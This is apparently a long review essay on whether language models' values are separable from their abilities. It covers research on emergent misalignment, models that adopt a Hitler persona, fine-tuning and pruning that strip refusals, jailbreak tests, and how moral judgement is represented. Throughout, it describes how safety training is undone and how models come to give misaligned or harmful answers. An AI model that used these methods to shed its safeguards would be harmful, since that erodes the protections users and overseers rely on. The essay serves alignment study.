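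The remaining repair changes the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. Betley and colleagues did this in a control experiment where users asked for insecure code for a class, and the resulting models seemed unharmed. But when Dubiński and colleagues gave the eight questions a similar classroom framing, GPT-4.1 models trained on that control data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. The control is still evidence that the user's stated purpose makes a large difference, but no longer that it makes the data harmless.

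Inoculation prompting, a related method, adds an instruction to every training example that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model can fit the examples without taking on a worse character. Researchers used it on data that had led GPT-4.1 to adopt the identity of Adolf Hitler. Without the method, the model gave Hitler's name as its own 31% of the time. In nine of ten training runs, the method suppressed this almost completely, but the name returned nearly every time when the prompt repeated the training instruction. In some runs, it also returned at substantial rates when the prompt gave the opposite instruction. The name returned much less often with a differently worded training instruction, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording.

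These results make it harder to say what values such a model has, because the same weights produce its behaviour on ordinary questions and in a coding context, and neither behaviour is more genuine than the other. The distinction between erased and disconnected also applies to bad behaviour. Training on good data can leave a learned bad character in the network but stop most prompts from triggering it, just as training on bad data can stop a model from refusing harmful requests while it still recognises the harm.

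### The pull back towards pre-training

Post-training may be easy to undo simply because it uses far less data than pre-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalise this idea mathematically in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call a model elastic if a small amount of further training can return it to roughly its state before post-training.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts text well can store it in few bits, because a token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is the training loss measured in bits. Training a model on several datasets then resembles finding one code for all of them. Since the code has limited capacity, training gives priority to compressing the largest dataset.

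Suppose the pre-training data have size *N*₁ and the post-training data have the much smaller size *N*₂. Someone now adds a little new data of a different kind, and the model gets worse at compressing both older datasets. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the losses are related roughly as follows:

loss on post-training data ≈ (*N*₁ / *N*₂) × loss on pre-training data

If the pre-training data are 10,000 times larger than the post-training data, further fine-tuning degrades the model's fit to the post-training data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on a stiff spring and a soft one joined end to end, where nearly all the stretching happens in the soft one.

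The proof simplifies by treating the model as trained on all the datasets at once, although post-training comes after pre-training and often uses reinforcement learning, which has no fixed dataset to compress. It also assumes that the datasets are distinct, that a few patterns account for most of each, and that the new data are small even compared with the post-training data. The ratio therefore isn't a forecast for a real model. The paper's experiments support the general pattern, though. Across models of several types and sizes, further fine-tuning quickly weakened the effects of post-training, and the decline slowed as the models approached their pre-trained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data.

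For values, the theory predicts that what a model learned in pre-training will outlast what post-training added. OLMo-3 is a good match, since its moral subspace dates from pre-training and its refusal direction mostly does not. Post-training also rotated the moral subspace, which allows a further test. If fine-tuning does pull a model back toward its pre-trained state, then fine-tuning that wears away OLMo-3's refusals should also rotate the subspace part of the way back. Reblitz-Richardson's ablations can't show this, since they delete a direction without retraining the model.

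The theory is less useful for explaining emergent misalignment, because Drake and Eberstadt found the same drift towards the pre-trained state in models that had not become misaligned.

### What fast relearning can show about erasure

It is tempting to read Wang and colleagues' result as proof that GPT-4o's good values had survived, since 120 examples seem far too few to teach them afresh. But the speed has to be compared with something. A suitable measure is the saving, the share of the training that a model can skip because it has learned the material before:

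saving = 1 − (examples needed to relearn) / (examples needed to learn from nothing)

Suppose a stripped model needs 120 examples to behave well again. If a model that never had post-training needs 6,000 to reach the same level, something must have survived the stripping. If it also needs only 120, the stripped model may have learned everything anew. Wang and colleagues and Rao and colleagues compared their retrained models with the same models at earlier stages, so their results don't show how many examples a model without post-training would need.

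Restoring good behaviour could well take only a few examples, even if fine-tuning had erased everything that post-training added. If the persona account is right, a pre-trained model can already represent both a conscientious adviser and a reckless one, and a few good examples may be enough to select the conscientious one. Fast relearning would then show only that the model had kept what it learned in pre-training.

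Ji and colleagues' theory suggests another reason for the fast recovery. The 6,000 examples of insecure code were the smallest and most recent body of data GPT-4o had learned from, so they should have been the easiest to override. Recovery after 120 examples may be better evidence of how weakly the bad training had taken hold than of how much of the good training was left.

Slow relearning would not prove erasure either, because a model can recover slowly for other reasons, such as poor training settings. But a large difference in relearning speed can be informative. The models pre-trained without certain material on biological weapons resisted long fine-tuning meant to teach it, and no experiment on refusal or emergent misalignment has found similar resistance.

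A better test would look for values that are absent from the retraining examples and that the model could not have learned in pre-training. General kindness is a poor candidate because web text contains many examples of it. An arbitrary rule set by the developer, such as a particular way of handling requests for medical doses, would be better. If a stripped model relearned general good conduct from advice about cars and then followed the dosing rule again, the rule must have remained in the weights.

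## Do values and abilities occupy different parts of the network?

If a model's good conduct depended on weights that nothing else used, someone could remove it without affecting anything else, and values and reasoning would be almost literally separate in the model. Two studies that looked for such a division seem to have opposite results. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the weight changes that make a model safe are intermixed with those that make it useful. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that deleting at most one weight in 100,000 stopped most harmful answers and left most other abilities intact.

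### The main directions of safety training

Ponkshe and colleagues began with the change that post-training makes to a model. For each block of weights, they subtracted the pre-trained values from the post-trained ones, which leaves a table of differences, Δ. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits any such table into a sum of simpler changes:

Δ = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

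Each term shifts the block's output along one direction, **u**, and σ gives the size of the shift. The directions are at right angles to one another, and those with the largest σ are the main directions of the change.

The researchers then fine-tuned the post-trained models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful questions and answers. They measured how much of each new update, Δ′, lay along the main directions:

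share = ‖PΔ′‖² / ‖Δ′‖²

P keeps only the part of the update along the chosen directions, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in a table. Suppose a block has 1,000 directions and we choose the main 250. An update with no special connection to them would have a share of about 25%. If the share were 60% for harmful training and 25% for mathematics, safety would seem to be stored in the main directions.

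The share of the update along the main directions rose in proportion to the number of directions counted, at the same rate for harmful and useful training, and randomly chosen directions gave the same result. But a change along the main directions seems to affect behaviour more than the same amount of change elsewhere, whatever the model is learning. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, which raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 0.47 to about 0.60 and its harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they kept only the part of the update along the main half of the directions, accuracy was 0.55 and harmfulness 1.80. With random directions instead, the figures were 0.52 and 1.68. The differences are small, but both measures were higher with the main directions.

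That explains why filtering out these directions as a defence also made the models worse at mathematics. The filtering reduced harmfulness no faster than filtering out random directions did.

To test whether safety occupies some other set of directions, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). If safety had its own directions, post-training and harmful fine-tuning should both change them, in opposite ways, and so overlap strongly. But the strongest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and fine-tuning on mathematics. This comparison may be flawed, because both of those updates start from the same post-trained model and may share whatever is easiest to change from there, whereas post-training starts from the pre-trained model.

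Post-training also teaches far more than safety, so its main directions might reflect helpfulness for that reason alone. The researchers therefore also trained the pre-trained models only on answers labelled safe. The results were similar, and the strongest overlap was now between safety and mathematics. The results were also similar when the safety training used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. But a pre-trained model that learns to give safe answers probably also learns to answer questions, so even this training may not isolate safety.

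Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts with those on two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The main directions of the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those of the mathematics prompts. This result and the finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction separates harmful from harmless requests could both be true. Ponkshe and colleagues' method ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and refusal may be signalled along a direction with little variation, as Reblitz-Richardson reported for OLMo-3. Such a direction would rank low however much it affected behaviour.

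### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues collected harmful answers from versions of each model that had stopped refusing, and estimated for each weight how much worse the model would be at producing those answers without it. They made a similar estimate for ordinary tasks, then set to zero the weights that were important for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks.

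In a Llama model with eight billion weights, this means deleting roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of them. The researchers tested the pruned models with several kinds of jailbreak and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. One test combined a role-playing prompt with translation into nine languages, and pruning reduced the scores by more than 99% in all three main models (the Llama model and two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights). When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with gibberish, so they had not simply become more cautious.

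Pruning was less effective against a jailbreak that fills the prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying. With 256 examples, the Llama model's score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24, and with 16 examples it did not fall at all. But in the Qwen models, pruning almost stopped the same jailbreak from working.

The effect depends on which weights are deleted. When the researchers deleted an equal number of random weights of similar size, neither harmfulness nor ability changed. Deleting the next most important weights for harmful answers had a smaller effect than deleting the most important ones.

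The loss of other abilities was small on most of the 17 benchmarks and largest in following instructions. A separate test found a more serious loss on harmless questions about personal finance, a subject in which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. The Llama model refused 2.3% of the questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model never began a reply with an apology before pruning but did so in 73.0% of its replies afterwards, though it usually went on to answer. Pruning therefore largely spares other abilities on the standard benchmarks, but not on subjects close to the ones that models refuse to discuss.

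#### One mechanism for many harms

Orgad and colleagues tested whether each kind of harm has its own weights by choosing weights using one kind and testing the model on another. They excluded requests that belonged to both kinds, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Removing weights chosen from malware answers alone also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, and nearly every other pairing gave a similar result. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially, while their overlap with weights for trivia questions was close to zero.

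The method did not isolate factual knowledge. When the researchers used it to remove that knowledge, the models lost accuracy on trivia and the ability to write harmful answers at about the same rate. They conclude that the method isolated the ability to write harmful answers because of how models store that skill, and that it would not isolate just any target. They add that other skills may be just as separable. One comparison is too few to show how unusual harmful answers are in this respect.

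#### Training creates the separation

The pre-trained Llama model showed much less separation than the post-trained one. For a loss of at most five points on trivia, the researchers could cut the post-trained model's harmfulness by 92.2%, but the pre-trained model's by only 47.5%. The pre-trained Qwen models showed nearly as much separation as the post-trained ones, but they already refused 40% to 48% of the harmful requests, so their training data probably included examples of refusal.

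The published versions of OLMo-3, which Reblitz-Richardson also used, allow a closer look at when the separation appears. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness the researchers achieved while trivia scores fell by at most ten points. In one test they supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, and in the other they also disabled refusal.

| Stage of OLMo-3's training | Opening words supplied | Refusal disabled as well |
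|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 47.1% | not tested |
| Further pre-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| Imitating example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Learning to prefer better answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After OLMo-3 had learned from example answers, pruning worked mostly by making it refuse more. Pruning also damaged its ability to write harmful answers, but only after the model had learned to prefer better answers. The two training stages differ in more than safety data, and the researchers say finding the cause of the change would take a controlled experiment. A ten-point loss is also large for OLMo-3, which answered only about 33% to 45% of the trivia questions correctly before pruning.

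The separation also grew with model size. In the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, the researchers could not reduce harmful answers without a matching loss of ability, while in the models with 14 and 32 billion weights the two separated well. If post-training and size both increase the separation, the answer to this section's question depends on the model.

#### Writing harmful answers and recognizing harm

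The pruned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain why a request was harmful, but they refused to do so until Orgad and colleagues supplied the opening of each reply. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples brought back most of the harmful output, which means that much of the knowledge behind it must have survived. Some of the restored answers had the form of harmful instructions but no usable content.

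The researchers also pruned the weights for refusing, for explaining harm and for detecting it. The four sets of weights hardly overlapped, but removing refusal still made the models worse at detecting and explaining harm. One method of removing refusal led the 14-billion-weight Qwen model to give fluent but absurd explanations, such as that cyberattacks are harmful because they are expensive. The researchers could not remove harm detection from the Llama model without also damaging its trivia score and its coherence. These results are consistent with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that removing refusal worsened Llama's moral judgement.

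That way of removing refusal comes from an earlier study by Boyi Wei and colleagues, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). According to Orgad and colleagues, it traced safe behaviour to less than 3% of a model's weights. Their own method deletes about 2,600 times fewer weights than Wei's, and in Llama the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02%. Deleting either set stops most refusals, so a behaviour that one small deletion can remove may not have a single location. Wollschläger and colleagues similarly found several directions that each control refusal.

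Orgad and colleagues note that the weights they pruned are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. A model that kept only those weights would produce nothing meaningful, because writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, knowledge and planning, which the model uses for everything else. The pruned weights are one part of a process that extends across the network.

### How both results can be true

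Ponkshe and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues measured different things, and their results conflict less than their titles do. For one thing, a change can be important without being large. A typical block of weights in these models has about 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights, and a hundred-thousandth of that is 168. If post-training changed those 168 weights about as much as the others, they would make up 0.001% of the total change, and a method that ranks directions by size would miss them. A few scattered weights also don't line up along one direction. A model could therefore have a small set of weights that are critical for harmful answers and still have no "safety subspace" among its main directions of change.

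The two studies also tested different abilities. In Ponkshe and colleagues' study, filtering removed mathematical skill that the model was learning in the same training run as the harmful behaviour. Orgad and colleagues tested abilities the model had before they modified it. It may well be harder to separate two things a model learns at once than to remove one it learned long before, especially if post-training has already concentrated the older one in a few weights.

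For the argument from stripping, the more important difference is between harmful output and safe conduct. Pruning removes the ability to write harmful answers, but a person who loses the ability to write threatening letters has not become kinder. The "separate faculty" reading of a stripped model depends on the claim that a few weights hold the model's good values, and the finding that a few weights support its ability to write harmful answers doesn't imply that. Ponkshe and colleagues come closer to testing the claim, since they studied the changes that safety training makes to a model and found no separate place for them.

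Good conduct could still be easy to remove, even if training built it from the same directions as everything else.

Orgad and colleagues also used their method to find weights linked to emergent misalignment, and deleted them from the original models before fine-tuning on bad medical, sporting or financial advice. The fine-tuned models still learned to give the bad advice, but they misbehaved much less on other subjects. Deleting weights identified with one kind of advice often reduced the spread from another kind. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce the spread, so helping with a harmful request and having a bad character seem to depend on different weights.

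### Is there machinery for moral judgement?

This evidence concerns refusal, harmful output and disposition, so moral judgement might still have components of its own. Researchers have often called a part of a network "moral" because it responds differently to moral and neutral text, or because changing it changes a moral answer. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, argue that neither test is enough to show this. If a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong", a component that affects the answer might respond to the moral content, to any judgement of conduct against a norm, or just to the word "morally".

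To tell these apart, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, one version better than the other by some standard:

- moral: comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground;
- prudence: inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip;
- etiquette: greeting or avoiding the host on arriving at a party;
- aesthetic: trimming or hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion;
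- evidence: verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it.

Another group described how good a thing or situation was, such as the taste of strawberries, without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the purpose of the study rated the phrases, and 227 pairs passed. The annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 out of 3 and the pairs about other norms 0.2. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and main analyses before looking at any results. They tested 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights, half only pre-trained and half also post-trained to follow instructions.

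#### Finding the attention heads

The researchers ran each model on the worse phrase but copied in the output of one attention head from its run on the better phrase. The effect of that head, *e*, is how far the model's verdict moved, measured by the probability it gave to words such as "acceptable" and "wrong". They turned each effect into a share:

share of head *h* = |*e*ₕ| / (sum of |*e*| over all heads)

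Without this step, the results are easy to misread. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral prompts than on the original control prompts. Because nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral prompts, the comparison was little help in identifying which heads were special. The original controls also differed from the moral prompts in wording and in the answer words the researchers counted.

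For each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that an earlier search, using different phrases, had marked as the most moral. They divided these heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on pairs about other norms. Over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it did not (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had decided before the experiment to treat as no meaningful difference. By that standard, the heads contributed about as much when the model judged manners or evidence as when it made moral judgments.

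The models also depend on these heads. The table shows how much of a model's preference for the better phrase typically disappeared when the researchers replaced the heads' output with their average output.

| Prompt | Moral pairs | Pairs about other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Two example sentences, then "… is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Two example sentences, then "… is" | 18% | 21% |
| "… is" and nothing else | 24% | 22% |
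| A question asking if the phrase is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| "… is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| A choice between the two phrases | 24% | 21% |

Removing ten random heads usually caused a loss of about 1% to 3%. The researchers also used 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark written by others, where the loss was 37% to 39%. The result in the last row of the table is the least certain, because when a model had to pick between two options, removing random heads caused a loss of 5% to 7%, and removing the chosen heads did more damage than every random set in only about half of the models.

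These heads specialize in evaluating things, including making moral judgements. When the researchers showed the models the same two options but asked which contained a certain word, removing these heads did about as much damage as removing random ones, so they are not part of a general language ability that would affect any task.

The heads' effect extends beyond norms. They accounted for about a fifth more of the total effect on pairs about norms than on phrases about things. Liga and colleagues added 58 phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody is to blame, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt didn't include the word "morally", the heads' share of the effect was the same for these phrases as for phrases about conduct. When it did, their share was about halfway between those for norms and for things.

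#### What is specific to morality

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to moral prompts. Most of the features they found responded to the word "morally". These features activated almost as much on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a moral phrase, and they barely activated on a moral phrase without the word. This result depends on the autoencoders, which captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair.

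The models can still tell moral matters from others. When the researchers asked them to complete "… is a matter of", the models agreed with the annotators about the standard 81% to 92% of the time (chance is 20%). This information only slightly influences their verdicts. When the researchers removed or altered a direction associated with moral words in the eight smaller models, the preference for the better moral phrase typically fell by 2% to 11% in seven of them, and other judgements fell by less. Removing a few hundred neurons that respond differently to moral phrases lowered this preference by 5% to 9% in four Llama models.

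A final set of phrases tested whether these effects depend on moral content or only on subject matter. The phrases came in pairs that differed only in who would be harmed, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. Removing the same neurons affected both phrases in a pair by nearly the same amount, so the neurons were responding mostly to the situation. Even so, in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models judged harm to others more strongly than the same harm to oneself, and in none did they judge it less strongly.

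The study used only short English phrases and models with at most 14 billion weights, and the researchers read each verdict from single words instead of a conversation or an explanation. The ten heads account for only part of each judgement. But it is the most carefully controlled search for a moral faculty among the studies here, and it found almost none. The result also affects how to interpret Reblitz-Richardson's moral directions. These came from comparing moral texts with neutral ones, which can't show how much of a direction represents morality and how much represents good and bad in general.

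This counts against the view that values are a separate faculty and gives some support to the view that they are entangled with abilities, at least for moral judgement. Damaging a model's moral judgement through these heads would also damage its ability to judge risky plans and weak evidence, which a reasoner needs.

### The way a question is put, and the verdict

Moral reasoning may have finer divisions that comparing whole categories would miss. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) looked for a division between judging an act by a rule and judging it by its effects. Each scenario had two questions, one mentioning a social rule and one asking about outcomes. The answer to about half the questions was "acceptable", so a question's framing did not predict its answer.

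In three models with seven or eight billion weights, Shi found one direction that tracked the kind of question (correlations of 0.88 to 0.98) and another that tracked the verdict (0.86 to 0.91). Each direction was almost unrelated to what the other tracked. Pushing a Qwen model along the direction for the kind of question still changed its verdicts. These results are compatible because a model can represent a question's wording separately from its answer and still use the wording to reach that answer. On ten scenarios where a rule and the consequences pointed to opposite answers, pushing along this direction corrected mistakes on the rule questions and left the others unchanged, so the push did not simply make the model more approving.

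It is doubtful that the direction represents a style of moral reasoning. The questions came from templates, and a program that only counted words could also identify the kind of question every time. On 32 new questions with different wording, a classifier using the model's activations got 19 right (59%), and guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A simple keyword search got 75%. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of a moral question, and says they have not been shown to reason by rules or by consequences.

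### When moral value leaks into other judgements

Models that use shared machinery to judge every kind of good may sometimes confuse one kind with another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 sentences about acts that ranged from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. They wrote four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and four more that mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch, at different prices. People rated grammar and morality almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and the price of a watch does not depend on what its owner is doing.

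Many models mixed these judgements up. Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence is grammatically correct. The table shows how closely six models' ratings followed the right standard and how closely they followed human ratings of morality.

| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with morality | Price ratings: with real prices | Price ratings: with morality |
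|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The confusion went only one way, since the models' ratings of morality did not depend on grammar or price. Those ratings also agreed closely with people's (0.91 to 0.99). Large proprietary models did not show the problem, although some of their smaller versions did. Larger open models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The effect also appeared in the activations of pre-trained models, so post-training is not needed to cause it. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from ordinary language, which uses "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains alike.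 They also checked whether the models were just reacting to unusual text, since immoral acts and bad grammar are both rare. When they chose sentences that were equally predictable to the model at each level of grammar, its ratings of grammar and morality still had a correlation of 0.40.

They then intervened on the moral direction in three models. Deleting it gave unreliable results, so they subtracted twice as much, which reverses the direction, so that an activation extending 4 units along it would now extend −4. As expected, this made moral ratings worse, but in the middle layers it also made grammar and price ratings better. In the smaller Qwen model, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. That figure comes from the most favourable layer, and reversing a direction is a cruder change than removing it. The result is still notable because the entangled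 reading predicts that a model's other abilities should suffer when it loses its moral sense. Here the two were mixed together, and interfering with the moral direction improved the other abilities.

Entanglement can therefore mean that two abilities depend on the same parts of the network, as with the heads that Liga and colleagues found, or that one merely interferes with the other. Removing a model's moral judgement would damage its other abilities only in the first case. Cho and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that the mixing may also explain why the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread. If a model already represents different kinds of good close together, training it towards one kind of bad would also push it towards others.

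A shared representation of good and bad might also explain some side effects of removing refusal. Liga and colleagues computed one direction from pairs about non-moral norms, and adding it to the activations made all 14 models more favourable about everything, including things with no moral side. Fafuła found that models without their refusal direction became more optimistic about share prices. If the refusal direction partly overlaps with this general direction, deleting it could have this effect as well as making a model more likely to help with a crime. Measuring the angle between the two directions in the same model would be a simple way to check for this overlap.

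## What does a dissociation prove about separate components?

If fine-tuning removes a model's values but leaves its reasoning intact, one might infer that the two depend on separate components. This argument comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain injuries affect the mind. Neuropsychologists try to infer how a healthy mind is organized from which abilities a patient has lost and which have survived. They have debated for decades when this inference is sound, and much of that debate applies to language models too.

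### When one ability is just more fragile

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed an example in which damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This suggests that the temporal lobes serve sight and not touch. But as Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010), Teuber recognized that both abilities might depend on the same area, with sight more vulnerable to damage.

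Tim Shallice gave a simpler example in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. If a patient can still read common words but not rare ones, this does not show that the brain has a separate system for each, because rare words are harder. One system performs both tasks, and when damage reduces its capacity, the harder task fails first. Shallice called such a result a resource artefact.

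How well an ability survives damage can also depend on how thoroughly it was learned. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) trained a small simulated network on items, some of which followed a common rule, and presented some items 20 times as often as others. The network learned the frequent and rule-following items first. When he removed connections at random, it also lost those items last, although all the items shared the same connections.

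Refusal comes from a small amount of training near the end of a model's development, so it may be easy to lose, as a rare word is. Fine-tuning would then remove refusal and spare mathematics even in a network with no separate place for values. One of Halloran's results gives some support to this explanation. When he fine-tuned models to stop refusing, the ability that declined most was following exact instructions. That ability has nothing to do with ethics, but models also learn it mostly in post-training.

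Developers could test this explanation by using post-training to teach a model a morally neutral habit, such as ending every answer with a one-line summary, with about as much training as its refusals received. If ordinary fine-tuning then weakened both at the same rate, the fragility of refusal would be evidence about late training and not about values.

### Opposite losses in two patients

Teuber's solution was to look for the reverse case as well. In a double dissociation, one patient loses the first ability and keeps the second, while another loses the second and keeps the first. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) gives the textbook example of Broca's area, where damage impairs speaking, and Wernicke's area, where damage impairs understanding speech. If speaking were simply easier to damage than understanding, no patient should lose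 understanding and still be able to speak.

One patient's symptoms can fit a theory that another patient's symptoms contradict. In the 1960s, psychologists believed that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory. The patient known as HM fit this view. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, he could no longer store new events, but he could still repeat six digits in order. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then studied KF, who had a head injury. When KF heard two digits, he could repeat only the first, yet he learned new material normally. His long-term memory worked even though his short-term memory was impaired, so memories had to have another route into long-term storage.

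Shallice warned that even opposite losses can come from one system. In the invented scores below, performance on task 2 falls steadily with damage, while performance on task 1 holds up well at first and then collapses.

| Patient | Damage to the system | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 95 | 60 |
| B | 80% | 10 | 20 |

Shallice's test for a double dissociation compares the patients with each other on each task, and each patient must outscore the other on one of them. This rules out cases where both patients have the same injury and one has it worse. In the table, patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does the opposite. But B has a worse case of A's injury, and A outscores B on both tasks, so a single system is enough to explain the scores.

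### What the scores alone can establish

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a still stricter pattern, the reversed association, in 1988 and returned to the wider question in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Suppose a single quantity inside a system determines the scores on two tasks, and each score only ever moves in one direction as the quantity grows. The two scores must then always move together or always move in opposite directions. If some changes to the system move them together and others move them in opposite directions, no single such quantity can determine both scores.

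Qi and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo have this form. Training on 100 harmful examples left the model less safe and worse at conversation than the original. The version trained on Alpaca's everyday tasks was safer than that one but worse at conversation. The results also meet Shallice's requirement, since each fine-tuned version does better than the other on one measure.

A reversed association supports only a modest conclusion. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij showed that most arrangements of two processes could produce one, including arrangements in which both tasks use both processes. Dunn and Kirsner had claimed that the two processes must be independent of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij gave a counterexample in which one process has strength *p* and the other always has strength −*p*². A task that adds them scores *p* − *p*², which rises to 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and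 falls back to 0 when *p* is 1. So a score can rise and then fall even though neither process varies independently of the other.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores therefore show that safety and conversational skill depend on more than one thing inside the model, which few people would have doubted. They don't show that either ability has a separate component.

### Opposite deficits from one network

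Patients have shown a double dissociation between reading concrete words, such as "table", and abstract ones, such as "truth". One patient read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while another read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. The usual explanation would be that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged this inference with a simulated network that learned to read 40 words.

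Plaut's network had no such modules, because all its connections helped to process both concrete and abstract words. Some connections carried signals forward from spelling towards meaning and produced a rough first guess, which others refined by looping back. In the network, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they relied more on the looping connections. Removing 20% of the forward connections severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the looping connections did more harm to concrete words.

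Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the dispute is mainly about the word "module", which researchers use for very different things. The network did have two parts with different jobs, guessing and refining, but an investigator who named them after the words they affected most would have misunderstood the network. An investigator could make the same mistake with two interventions on a language model, one that mainly damages refusal and one that mainly damages mathematics.

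Other simulations produced opposite deficits with even less structure. Davies describes one by Christopher Kello and colleagues, who changed a single number, a multiplier on the signals reaching the network's middle units. With a low multiplier, the network handled unfamiliar items better than exceptions to the rules, and with a high one it handled the exceptions better.

Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow made 13,720 copies of a network that had learned English plurals and past tenses, and removed a random 1% of the connections from each. By their strictest standard, 126 copies lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and one copy did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett, who reported an earlier network of this kind in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), describe such cases as the tails of a bell curve, where random damage happened to hurt one ability more than the other.

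Which of two abilities suffers more from damage can also depend on what the network learned. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, reproduced a model of knowledge about objects. Adding noise to its weights impaired its naming of animals more than its naming of man-made objects. When they trained the same design on different items and cut connections, naming man-made objects suffered more. They traced the effects to statistical properties of the items, such as how many features the animals and objects had. If language models behave similarly, which abilities seem to survive the loss of refusal may depend on the training data as much as on how the network is organized.

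Chater (2003) also argues, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, that a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities depend on separate systems. One person can be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, although both foods pass through the same digestive system. Chater adds that damage can impair one task and spare another because the spared task can still be done another way. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write well with it, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit. Similarly, a language model with weakened reasoning might still answer a familiar type of exam question from memory, and its benchmark score would make its reasoning look intact.

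### What defenders of the inference reply

Bullinaria's main reply is that many simulated double dissociations disappear in larger networks. Some early simulations used networks so small that individual units acted as modules. When he and Chater enlarged the networks, only single dissociations remained, with the better-learned items always more robust. The exception was a contrast between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, where frequency favors the first group and regularity favors the second.

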